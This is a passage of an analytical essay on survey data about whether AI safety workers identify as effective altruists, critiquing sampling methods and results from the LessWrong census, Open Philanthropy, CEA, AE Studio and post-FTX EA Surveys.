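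The 2024 census allows a better filter because it asked whether respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. The 62 people who did are more likely to do safety work than a random person in "Computers (AI)", and the group can include people in policy. The margin of error for a group this size would be about 12 percentage points. But this filter selects people for belonging to a community, and people who like to say they belong to communities may be more willing to say it about EA too. The filter would also miss a safety engineer who thinks of the work as just a job.

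The blog's files are more promising because they are larger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* lists what the public version leaves out or groups together, such as email addresses, exact ages, very high incomes and some answers about politics and sex. Occupation and EA identity are not on the list. If 5% of the roughly 5,500 people in the file worked in AI (an invented share), that would be 275 people, and the margin of error would fall to about 6 points. The larger sample would still not separate AI safety from other AI work, because the category covers both.

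No one appears to have published AI safety workers' answers to the effective altruism questions in either survey series. Adding a question about whether a respondent's main paid work aims to reduce severe risks from AI would make it possible to separate out their answers. The LessWrong organiser already accepts questions from neighbouring communities. If even 2% of Astral Codex Ten respondents did such work, they would number more than 100, and the share identifying as effective altruists could be estimated in the first year with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Comparing that with the following year's result would begin to show whether the share was changing.

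## Invitation-only surveys of AI safety experts in 2020, 2023 and 2026

Some surveys, unlike the EA Survey and the LessWrong census, went only to people the organisers picked. They reached staff at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind who rarely take the open surveys or can't be singled out in the data. The organisers published no results on whether respondents call themselves effective altruists. They did ask about engagement with EA, what brought people into the field, and how closely AI safety should be tied to the movement. An EA organisation or a large funder of EA ran each survey, which limits what even those answers can show.

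### The 2020 baseline

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety and EA organisations, surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work. It wanted to learn what had helped them get that far, so that it could fund more of it. The survey is the main record of such people from before FTX failed.

Staff asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, EA community building and other fields to recommend people with promising careers. Advisers were supposed to recommend someone only if they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see that person barred from the field. Their opinion of the person's career also had to have risen a good deal since mid-2017, which excluded people they had already rated highly by then. The grantmaker Claire Zabel then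 adjusted the list with advice from colleagues.

The last criterion was that invitees should know EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas well enough, or have close enough ties to someone in the community, that a long and personal questionnaire would not seem strange to them. A machine learning researcher who worked on safety but had no contact with EA would probably not have been invited, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how many AI safety workers were effective altruists in 2020.

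Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) responded, a high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, even with a $200 payment. Answers from the other 25 could not have changed any percentage by more than about ten points. But the high response rate does not make up for omissions from the invitation list, and Open Philanthropy expected that it had missed many people because no adviser thought of them.

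Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to pursue. Three categories concerned AI: technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous group for forecasters and other staff of AI labs. Rose could place people in these categories based on their career plans alone, even if they had never held a job in AI safety. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest in two or more areas, so Rose had to choose one for them. Many others went into an "unsure" category because they were young and undecided. The published results do not appear to split the answers about EA by category, so the AI respondents' answers can't be separated from those of the biosecurity people and community builders.

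The closest question to one about identity was the five-level engagement scale, worded as in that year's EA Survey. Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged than the EA Survey's, which Rose attributed to how they were chosen. As in the EA Survey, some Open Philanthropy respondents may have chosen the top level only because of their employer.

Open Philanthropy asked people to rate their satisfaction with the EA community, excluding adjacent communities, from 1 to 10, and invited anyone without much of a relationship to the community to skip the question. About 90% answered, with a mean of roughly 7.5. Around 7% had also skipped the engagement question, so some of the missing answers probably came from people who were tired or in a hurry. Very few respondents seem to have felt that they had no relationship with the EA community, which is consistent with an invitation list drawn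 up partly on the basis of such relationships.

### Influence is a different question

Open Philanthropy also asked what had mattered most in people's lives. It coined the phrase "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" for a cluster of recent ideas about using a substantial part of one's resources to do as much good as possible. The cluster included longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks and parts of the thinking around LessWrong. "Adjacent" described the ideas here, whereas people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are describing their distance from a community. Someone who went to work on AI safety after reading Nick Bostrom on machine intelligence would count as influenced by EA/EA-adjacent ideas even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

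Respondents brainstormed everything that had increased the good they expected to do, with instructions to look beyond EA, and then picked the four most important factors. Open Philanthropy counted 867 answers and judged that 45 to 50% were clearly related to EA or EA-adjacent ideas and communities. The rest included factors such as a supportive family or an open mind.

This is a share of answers, so it is little evidence of the share of people. The result would be 50% if every respondent had named two related factors and two unrelated ones, but also if half had named four related factors and the other half four unrelated ones. EA/EA-adjacent ideas would have mattered to everybody in the first case and to only half in the second.

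People's accounts of how they first encountered these ideas show that it can be hard to say who came in through EA. According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent first heard of the ideas in 2015, at age 20. Thirteen people described finding two parts of the cluster separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and some learned only later that the two were connected. If one of them later worked in AI safety, a survey could reasonably record their route as either EA or LessWrong.

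Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data were mostly success stories and would miss anyone whom the EA community had driven away. The list was especially likely to omit people who would reject the label, such as someone who encountered EA at university, disliked it and later joined a safety team at an AI company. The answers also weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and some respondents presumably hoped for its grants.

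### A second wave after FTX

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, gives some of the results. The respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They again listed their four most important influences without any prompting. These are some of the answers from 329 people:

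| Influence named in the top four | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| The EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| FTX's grantmaking fund | 7 | 2% |

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaking team was funding. This figure can't be compared with the 45 to 50% from 2020 to show that EA's influence had grown, because the 2020 figure is a share of answers covering a whole cluster of ideas, while the 2023 figure is the share of people who named one funder's grantees. The organisers also recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence they were trying to measure, and respondents who knew who was running the survey may have had those organisations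 in mind.

Even the 25% for university groups does not measure EA groups alone. The same post includes hand-picked accounts from people in the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind credits the EA group at Cambridge and a careers call with 80,000 Hours, among other things. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, credits the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student club devoted to AI. If both had taken the survey and listed their groups, they would presumably have counted in the top row of the table.

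In a survey held after FTX collapsed, seven people named its fund as one of the biggest influences on their careers. Evidently, people could credit FTX with their start in the field whatever they thought of it by then, and the same is true of crediting EA.

The author, whose job is to fund programmes that bring people into AI safety, thinks that before 2023 many more people doing important work in the field got involved through EA, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This matches Olvera's impression. The survey can't confirm it, because it mostly recorded influences from 2020 to 2022.

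### What experts and EA organisers wanted in 2023

Also in 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) held the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who lead work on the EA community itself. The organisers sent one questionnaire to AI safety experts and another to the meeting's invitees. Both covered how EA and AI safety should relate.

Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, reported the experts' answers. The organisers had written to 54 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy, and 19 (35%) replied. Eight did only technical work, eight only governance and strategy, and three both. No published question was about the experts' own identity. Justen and colleagues advised treating the results as the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well.

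A majority of the experts agreed that most EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. However, 35 of the 54 people invited did not answer, so this may not have been the majority view among everyone invited. The advice is also about organisations, and a committed effective altruist might agree with it because they think a policy group will get more meetings with officials if its name doesn't link it to a movement. Two of the experts worried that moving nearly all of EA's resources into AI safety would strengthen the association between the two, which is also a concern about reputation.

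On average, the experts thought that engaging with EA somewhat improves people's AI safety work. Fourteen of them rated its effect, comparing equally talented people, at a mean of 4.9, apparently on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. "Engaging" meant things like attending EA Global or being active in a student group. About five experts said that sustained contact with EA helped, for example through better reasoning or more sensible priorities. Experts also criticized EA for an air of cultishness and for steering promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

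Fourteen answers is not many, but chance is the smaller worry here. The standard deviation was 1.0, so if the 14 had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean would be

4.9 ± 2.16 × 1.0 / √14 = 4.9 ± 0.6

or about 4.3 to 5.5, which is still above neutral. What the formula leaves out is that CEA chose whom to ask. Justen and colleagues pointed out that CEA is less likely to know experts who think EA makes people's work worse.

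Thirteen experts also rated how "non-EAs doing important AI safety work" view EA. The mean was 4.0, with favourable and unfavourable answers evenly split and several neutral ones. The experts were guessing at their colleagues' opinions, and a guess of "neutral" may just mean that the subject never comes up. In asking the question in 2023, CEA staff assumed that people who were not effective altruists were doing important AI safety work. Thirteen experts accepted that premise enough to answer, but nobody asked them how many such people there were.

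The other questionnaire went to 45 people invited to the meeting, and 41 replied, most of them in early August 2023. William MacAskill was on the invitation list, along with staff of CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 | 1.4 |
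| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Some EA principles should become a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| EA should promote AI safety ideas more than its other ideas | 4.5 | 1.5 |

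These 41 people are the most useful comparison group in any of the invitation-only surveys. The organisers did not ask whether they called themselves effective altruists, but people who run the movement's main institutions mostly do, or did then. Yet they agreed most strongly with bringing in many more people from outside EA, and they wanted AI safety presented to newcomers without EA ideas attached. Calling for more distance between AI safety and the movement is therefore poor evidence that someone in the field has given up the label, and the same applies to the experts' majority for dropping the brand.

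The organisers' wish for "many more" outsiders might also suggest that they saw a field still full of effective altruists nine months after FTX collapsed, since people seldom ask for many more of something already plentiful. Governance experts agreed with the statement about outsiders much more than technical experts did. But both groups were judging partly from the people around them, and the people around a CEA organiser are not a representative sample of the field. Some may also have wanted more people of every background, whatever the field's make-up.

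The organisers rated the effect of FTX on their own work at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change). Their comments were about better governance, more checks on donors and leaders, and preparing for crises. Someone could make these changes and still identify as an effective altruist.

### The 2026 summit and who was in the room

In February 2026 CEA surveyed attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and other work on existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers made public. The organisers gave no response rate and acknowledged that asking for this consent made the sample more selective.

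The survey had no question about EA. Attendees estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100 (median 25%) and the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs (median 2033). They also said which risks deserved more resources. Many effective altruists hold similar views, but so do people who reject EA, so the answers don't show which attendees identify as effective altruists.

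The 2026 survey is relevant here mainly because of an argument about who was invited. *CEA's Summit on Existential Security 2023* says that a committee of eight advisers selected some of the roughly 160 attendees at that earlier meeting, and about 25 other people recommended lesser-known contacts. CEA said then that it might expand this method if the event went well, and the organisers of the 2026 meeting may have used a similar one.

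When the 2026 results came out, a critic objected that CEA had picked attendees whose beliefs already matched those of one cluster. The critic identified this cluster with EA and two of its hubs, Constellation (a shared workplace for AI safety in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an Oxford building that has housed several EA organisations). They guessed that the cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A second complaint was that influential memos had urged attendees to take the danger of humans seizing power with AI more seriously before the survey found 43 of 59 in favour of spending more on it, and that the organisers then presented this result as what the field's leaders believe.

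An organiser replied that selecting for such views was fair at an event about existential risk. The organiser conceded that the memos had some effect but thought it was small. Attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent for most of the time, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, though the organiser did not have full data on this.

A second critic said the reply missed the point because several other groups worry about existential risk without belonging to the cluster. The critic named the circle around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and Anthropic staff. An attendee thought about two and a half of these five groups had been decently represented.

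The critics are right that this kind of selection could bias estimates of how many AI safety workers identify as effective altruists, and the organiser largely conceded the point. The size of the bias depends on how much people inside and outside the cluster differ. Suppose the cluster makes up 30% of AI safety workers, as a critic guessed, and that 80% of people inside it and 20% of people outside it accept the label (the last two figures are invented). The true share is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. A survey that reached only the cluster would report 80%. A survey that drew half its respondents from outside the cluster would report 50%, still 12 points too high.

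Choosing people by reputation also favours people who have been around for a while. In 2020, Open Philanthropy found that its respondents had typically heard of EA/EA-adjacent ideas two to four years before they came to its advisers' attention, even though it had tried to find recent arrivals. The delay will be longer for a summit of leaders. Most of the field had probably joined after November 2022, but someone who took a first job in AI safety in 2024 was unlikely to be invited as a leader in early 2026. If newcomers identify with EA less than the people who hired them, it will take years for that difference to appear in a survey of leaders.

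It would be equally wrong to count the 59 as effective altruists because a critic called their outlook an EA one. The critic was talking about beliefs and workplaces, and someone like the hypothetical Marta could share both and still call herself "adjacent".

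## The 2024 AE Studio survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, posted a survey online for alignment researchers instead of inviting them from a list. Alignment is the technical part of AI safety, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The company wanted to learn about the researchers' personalities, moral values and opinions of their field. It also surveyed effective altruists and published many differences between the two groups, but it did not publish how many of the researchers were effective altruists themselves.

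### Two forms for two groups

*Survey for alignment researchers* (Berg, 2024) appeared on LessWrong on 3 February 2024, and *Survey for EAs* (Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson, 2024) followed on the EA Forum on 22 February. Nearly all of the roughly 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists who answered came through posts on those two sites. AE Studio estimated that the first form would take 10 to 15 minutes and the second 5 to 10, though one researcher who timed it took 30. For each eligible respondent, the company gave $40 to an organisation of their choice. Researchers were eligible if they had grant funding at the time, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

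According to the joint write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the second form was for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. The launch post was less strict and offered a donation for every "EA-affiliated individual" who answered. But alignment researchers who were also effective altruists already had their own form, posted 19 days earlier, and had little reason to fill in both.

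One reader asked how AE Studio had handled the large overlap between the two communities. Cameron Berg, who worked on both surveys, replied that some overlap was unavoidable. Both surveys had asked how involved people were in alignment, and the answers differed so much that Berg considered the samples distinct. This is good evidence that few of the 250 effective altruists worked on alignment, but it provides no evidence about how many of the 125 alignment researchers were effective altruists. Estimating that would require asking the researchers how involved they were in EA.

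The EA sample is also looser than the five-hour rule suggests. A commenter on the post by Cameron B and colleagues had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, gave away all income above a cap and volunteered for an animal charity, but could not honestly claim to be "actively involved" under that rule. Berg agreed that the form should have said "direct work" and encouraged the commenter to answer anyway. The published donations cover 164 effective altruists, so up to about a third of the sample may not have met the rule, though some of that third probably answered after the donations stopped on 9 March.

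### How the groups differed

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 125 | About 250 |
| Men | 84% | 60% |
| Ratio of men to women | About 9 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |
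| Compassion | High | Higher |
| Liberty | Slightly towards it | Slightly away from it |

The last two rows come from a questionnaire on moral values. Compassion covers empathy, fairness and care for vulnerable people. Liberty covers individual freedom, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth.

AE Studio compared these scores with a rank test, which pairs every researcher with every effective altruist and counts how often one outscores the other. The 125 researchers and 250 effective altruists form 31,250 pairs. The published count for compassion is 8,349, which implies that the effective altruist scored higher in about 73% of pairs, if ties count as half.

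The liberty result is harder to accept. If the two groups had the same distribution of scores, the count would average 15,625, and chance alone would move it by 1,000 or more about a third of the time. The published count is 16,035, only 410 higher, yet the write-up gives a p-value of about zero, which means chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Either the test left out several dozen people or one of the numbers is wrong. Rerunning the test on the public data could settle this.

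### Why different averages say little about the label

The table does not show whether the 125 researchers identify as effective altruists, because they filled in the alignment form on the basis of their jobs. It would look the same if all of them accepted the label, making the two groups parts of one movement, or if none did, making them separate communities.

Many people in the EA sample also cared most about causes unrelated to AI. Of the 164 donations, 96 went to GiveWell's fund for its top charities, an animal welfare fund or a group that works on wild animals. People who work on animal welfare would probably differ from people who study neural networks in age, gender and politics, even if they had all discovered EA at the same student society.

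An analyst might try to use the averages to estimate the maximum share of alignment researchers who are effective altruists. If effective altruists in alignment were as progressive as the EA sample, 80% of them would be progressive. Only 55% of all the researchers were progressive, so effective altruists could make up at most 55 ÷ 80 = 69% of the researchers. The same assumption about gender gives a much lower maximum of 9 ÷ 30 = 30%, since about 9% of the researchers were women, compared with about 30% of the EA sample.

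But this assumes that effective altruists who do technical research resemble other effective altruists. That is hard to believe for gender, because computer science and engineering are heavily male regardless of what people in those fields think of EA. Testing the assumption would require a sample of effective altruists who work on alignment, but AE Studio designed its second form to exclude them.

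### What researchers wrote about themselves

Judging by the published results, the question on the alignment form closest to the effective altruist label was an optional written one about how the typical alignment researcher differs from other people, including "the typical EA/rationalist type". AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers. According to the company's takeaways from that summary, alignment researchers stand out from EA/rationalist types for their technical backgrounds, practical work on AI and mix of ambition and intrinsic motivation. Respondents also saw "pragmatic altruism" as typical of the field.

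This is weak evidence that alignment researchers are distant from EA. The question prompted people to name differences, and it treated effective altruists and rationalists as one type. It was also about the typical researcher, whom respondents may have seen as quite unlike themselves. A committed effective altruist could write that alignment researchers are more technical than most effective altruists. The summary also doesn't include counts, so readers can't tell how many answers it reflects.

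AE Studio's website has a second version of the results, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which omits the EA sample and never uses the term "EA". The quoted question now asks about "the typical rationalist type" instead. Berg and colleagues do not explain the changes. The page covers only the alignment survey, so an editor may have cut comparisons that no longer made sense there. Still, anyone who read only this version would not know that the survey form had mentioned EA.

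Neither version reports a question about whether researchers call themselves effective altruists or take part in the EA community. Each form asked respondents how engaged they were with their own community, which for researchers was the alignment community. The EA form also asked whether the FTX crisis reflected deeper problems with EA's philosophy or community, and opinion was spread almost symmetrically around the middle. Neither version reports a matching result for researchers. The repository *alignment survey dashboard* holds the anonymised answers from both surveys, so anyone can look there for a question that the write-ups left out.

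### Doubts about who answered

One reader of the results had started the alignment survey but gave up because it was long and the questions didn't interest them. They guessed that the people who finished were mostly junior and often not fully employed as researchers, and that many of the "leaders" among them ran small or informal groups. They also thought a little-known company would have trouble getting candid answers from established people. They described these guesses as speculation.

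Berg replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. Berg also argued that a $40 donation for 15 minutes worked out to $160 an hour, which should have been enough to interest busy researchers.

Berg's figures rule out a sample made up mostly of hobbyists, but the sample could still be fairly junior. "Funding" could mean a stipend for a few months, and most respondents had been in the field for less than two years, although 18% of the sample, or about 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The list of employers shows only that at least one person from each responded. Google DeepMind is not on it, but some respondents did not name an employer.

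A second reader had heard about the survey in the chat workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was then in doubt. They filled it in largely for the $40 and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey. Berg replied that the camp had publicly asked for money, which could explain its popularity, and that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

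The same reader used AE Studio's online tool to compare researchers who had published a paper with those who had not. About 55% of the published researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of the others. Berg said the main results held up under this kind of filtering, but the two groups differed by 20 points on this question, so some answers depend heavily on experience. Identification with EA could well be one of them. About a quarter of the respondents had been in the field for a year or less, so they had started after FTX failed. If newcomers accept the EA label less often, the share who identify with EA in a survey like this one would depend on how many newcomers answered.

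### The dispute with Rethink Priorities

A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, objected to AE Studio's finding that effective altruists considered global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. AE Studio had reported this under a heading that described their views on longtermism as "lukewarm". In the EA Survey, committed effective altruists tend to favour AI risk over those causes. The researcher showed results for more than 500 people who worked at EA organisations and more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups put AI risk and biosecurity ahead of global poverty and animal welfare.

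Berg replied that AE Studio had looked for people who spent over five hours a week on a cause, a narrower group than the EA Survey's respondents. The questions also differed, since AE Studio asked how promising each cause was and Rethink Priorities asked how much of the community's resources it should get. The Rethink Priorities researcher agreed that the wording could explain part of the gap, but said that the EA Survey also had more highly involved people, who favoured AI risk under any definition of involvement. Berg conceded that the EA Survey's figures were a better guide to action. AE Studio later changed the heading to say that effective altruists were "not collectively aligned" about longtermism.

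Another possible explanation is that AE Studio aimed the EA form at people outside technical alignment, which left out many of the effective altruists who care most about AI. The EA Survey includes them. Their absence may also help explain a result that surprised AE Studio: respondents rated AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but predicted that the EA community would rate it at 4.43. They were predicting the views of the whole community, including the alignment researchers the form was not meant for.

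The missing researchers cannot account for the entire gap, though. Even if every one of them had given AI risk a 5, they would have to make up half of the community to raise the average to 4.43:

0.5 × 3.84 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.42

Dividing people this way also removes effective altruists who do alignment work from the EA sample. This makes the movement look less interested in AI than it is, and makes alignment researchers look further from the movement than they may be.

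### Surveys by training and support organisations

Organisations that train or advise newcomers to the field could easily ask them whether they identify as effective altruists, but the results these organisations publish are mostly about careers.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two early surveys. AI Safety Support, which helped people who wanted to work in the field, ran one in early 2021. It asked what information people were missing, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. Someone who helped run it estimated from the timing of responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Most surveys of this field instead recruited through EA organisations or LessWrong. The analysis reports no result on EA identity.

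The second survey was for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that BlueDot Impact later ran. Organisers announced the survey on LessWrong, and 61 people answered. Most planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding. The analysis doesn't cover EA identity either.

BlueDot Impact also followed up 342 people who had taken its alignment course, using their online profiles and an alumni survey in January 2024. It estimated that 123 of them were working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when they were accepted. A list like this would be a much better sampling frame than a forum post, because the organisers know who is on it and could report how many replied. Asking those 123 people whether they identify as effective altruists would give a usable figure, though only for AI safety workers who took this course.

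Apart Research, which runs research events, wrote a form about attitudes to AI safety among people in the EA and rationality communities. Like the EA Survey, it doesn't sample AI safety workers as a group, so it can't show how many of them are effective altruists. Other data remain private, but in the comments on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of the Alignment Jam research events offered to share several surveys on request, including one in which 70 people explained what had persuaded them about AI risk.

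MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, focuses its surveys on what alumni do next. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which 123 alumni answered questions about their current work, funding, publications and how much they credited MATS. Participation was voluntary, and successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to respond.

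A question on application forms would reach more people than one in alumni surveys. MATS recorded the gender of 719 applicants to two programmes that began in 2024 and early 2025, and used the answers to compare men's and women's research interests. Another optional question on the same form could show how many applicants accept the EA label and whether the share changes from year to year. Applicants might still give the answer they think selectors prefer, so MATS would do better to ask after making its decisions.

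## What changed after the FTX collapse

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about FTX in December 2022 and again a year later. The published results cover satisfaction, trust and behaviour, but not how many people had stopped calling themselves effective altruists, and they don't separate out AI safety workers. Even so, they are the most direct evidence of how people inside the movement reacted.

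### The December 2022 survey

The 2022 EA Survey was already open when FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities, working with CEA, added a section about the crisis and made a separate form for people who had already finished the main survey. The section received 1,012 responses and the form 300, for a total of 1,312. About 80% of people offered the section agreed to answer it, compared with 83% who had agreed to answer optional questions on other subjects before the change, so the topic of FTX doesn't seem to have deterred many people.

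| Reaction to the FTX crisis | Share |
|---|---|
| Has concerns about EA "meta" organisations, such as CEA and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| Has concerns about the EA community and its norms | 55% |
| Has concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| Wants the community to look very different | 39% |
| Is less likely to associate with EA publicly | 38% |
| Has substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leaders | 31% |
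| Has concerns about EA's principles or philosophy | 25% |

People doubted the movement's institutions much more than its ideas. Two thirds disagreed that FTX had given them concerns about EA's principles.

The 38% who agreed is the result most relevant to whether people identify as effective altruists, but it does not mean that 38% stopped identifying that way. About half of them agreed only somewhat. The statement was also about associating with EA in public, so someone who had stopped mentioning EA to colleagues could agree with it while still thinking of themselves as an effective altruist.

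The only published breakdown relevant to AI safety is by cause. The higher people rated longtermist causes (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks), the fewer concerns they reported and the less they agreed that they would distance themselves from EA. People who favoured global poverty and mental health tended to report more concerns and to agree more that they would distance themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that FTX drove away effective altruists who care about AI faster than others. But, as in the 2024 results on causes, many of the people who rated AI risk highly probably did not work on it.

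When the results came out in March 2023, one commenter expected that a survey taken then would look significantly worse, because more bad news about the movement had emerged since December 2022. Rethink Priorities planned a follow-up within two or three months but did not start it until December 2023.

### A year later

The follow-up ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and had 398 respondents. Rethink Priorities emailed the roughly 1,600 people from the previous survey who had agreed to further contact, and also announced the follow-up on the EA Forum. Even if all 398 respondents came from the email, about three quarters of those emailed did not take part.

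Compared with a year earlier, 39% said they were less engaged with EA, 29% said they were more engaged and 31% reported no change. The survey also asked about specific things people had stopped doing:

| Change in behaviour | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | 31% | 123 |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% | 60 |
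| Stopped engaging with EA spaces online | 6.8% | 27 |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA | 6.3% | 25 |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% | 22 |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% | 17 |
| Stopped donating | 2.5% | 10 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated as if everyone answered. Most of these changes were rare among people whose satisfaction was above the midpoint of the scale. The main exception was dropping the name, which was fairly common even among satisfied people, so it is poor evidence that someone had turned against the movement. Stopping work on EA projects is better evidence that someone had left, but the 17 people who did so are too few to support any conclusion about AI safety workers.

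FTX was only one of several complaints. Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason and 16% cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. If people with the second complaint were more likely to leave, the remaining effective altruists would be more supportive of the focus on AI on average, even if none of them had changed their views.

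Average satisfaction with the community, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell after the collapse and had mostly recovered by the end of 2024:

| When people answered | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 2020 EA Survey | 7.26 |
| 2022 EA Survey, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022 EA Survey, after the collapse | 6.95 or 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 EA Survey | 7.11 |

*EA Survey 2022* gives a lower figure for the period after the collapse than the follow-up does. The fall in satisfaction looks larger when people rely on memory. In December 2022, respondents rated their current satisfaction 0.54 points below the level they remembered from the start of November.

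People whom Rethink Priorities could match across both surveys had given an average rating of 7.4 soon after the collapse, but in the follow-up a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a slightly later low point, after more details had come out. Still, if a survey asked AI safety workers whether they had identified as effective altruists before FTX, some would probably misremember, and their current opinion of EA could influence their answers.

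The recovery in average satisfaction in 2024 also doesn't necessarily mean that existing members became more satisfied. People who first got involved that year averaged 7.55, compared with 6.25 for people who got involved before 2010, and an influx of more satisfied newcomers can raise the average on its own. *EA Survey 2022* reports that 84.1% expected to still be involved in three years, and the 2024 figure was almost the same, at 85.9%. But people who had already left were unlikely to be in either sample.

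In the 2024 survey, 53% of respondents chose an answer above the midpoint when asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement with EA. There is no earlier figure to compare this with. In the same survey, people who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, consistent with the pattern from December 2022.

### What the movement's leaders made of it

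In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a working group on whether the movement should recruit people under the EA name or through specific causes such as AI safety. Its eight members, including William MacAskill, came from Open Philanthropy, CEA, 80,000 Hours and an Oxford research institute. They met twice and then filled in an anonymous survey.

The eight members surveyed rated the harm to the EA brand from FTX and associated events at 4.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 10 (catastrophic damage), with answers from 3 to 6. Seven of them wanted to shift outreach towards specific causes. On a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant moving all outreach to specific causes, these seven gave answers from 6 to 8, and the remaining member chose 3. All eight wanted CEA to replace one of its three annual conferences with one on AI or existential risk, at least as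 an experiment.

None of the eight respondents wanted to get rid of the term "effective altruism". When asked whether effective altruists should make it taboo, all eight answered between 0 and 3 out of 10. Three did favour removing "EA" from the EA Forum's name.

The eight insiders estimated the damage rather than measuring it, although they had gathered a little evidence on how outsiders saw EA. Their views on outreach matter more here, because they had some power to act on them. The Open Philanthropy team that funded community building expected to put a larger share of its spending into specific longtermist fields and a smaller share into EA groups and events. This shift had begun before the working group met. If AI safety programmes recruit students who would once have joined an EA group, more people will enter the field without ever having called themselves effective altruists.

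### The fall in respondents

The EA Survey had fewer respondents after the FTX collapse, which is what we would expect if many people had left the movement. But the number of respondents also depends on how Rethink Priorities ran the survey.

| EA Survey | Count | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | People who accepted the label |
| 2015 | About 2,300 | People who accepted the label |
| 2017 | About 1,800 | People who accepted the label |
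| 2018 | 2,607 | People who accepted the label (3,537 in total) |
| 2019 | 2,513 | People who accepted the label |
| 2020 | 2,166 | People who accepted the label |
| 2022 | 3,567 | All respondents |
| 2024 | 2,078 | All respondents |

The 2014 survey is hard to compare with the others because some major EA organisations did not share it. The jump from 2020 to 2022 is partly due to a change in who is included, and the 2022 total is almost the same as the 2018 total.

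The fall from 2022 to 2024 is 42%. One commenter suspected that many left-wing members had left over the movement's scandals. To check, Rethink Priorities looked for about 3,200 of the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data and could not find about 2,470 of them, or 77%. The share was similar for people on the left (77%), the centre-left (73%) and the centre (74%), so there was no sign that left-wing members were especially likely to leave. Some of the missing people had presumably left EA, while others didn't take the survey or gave a different email address.

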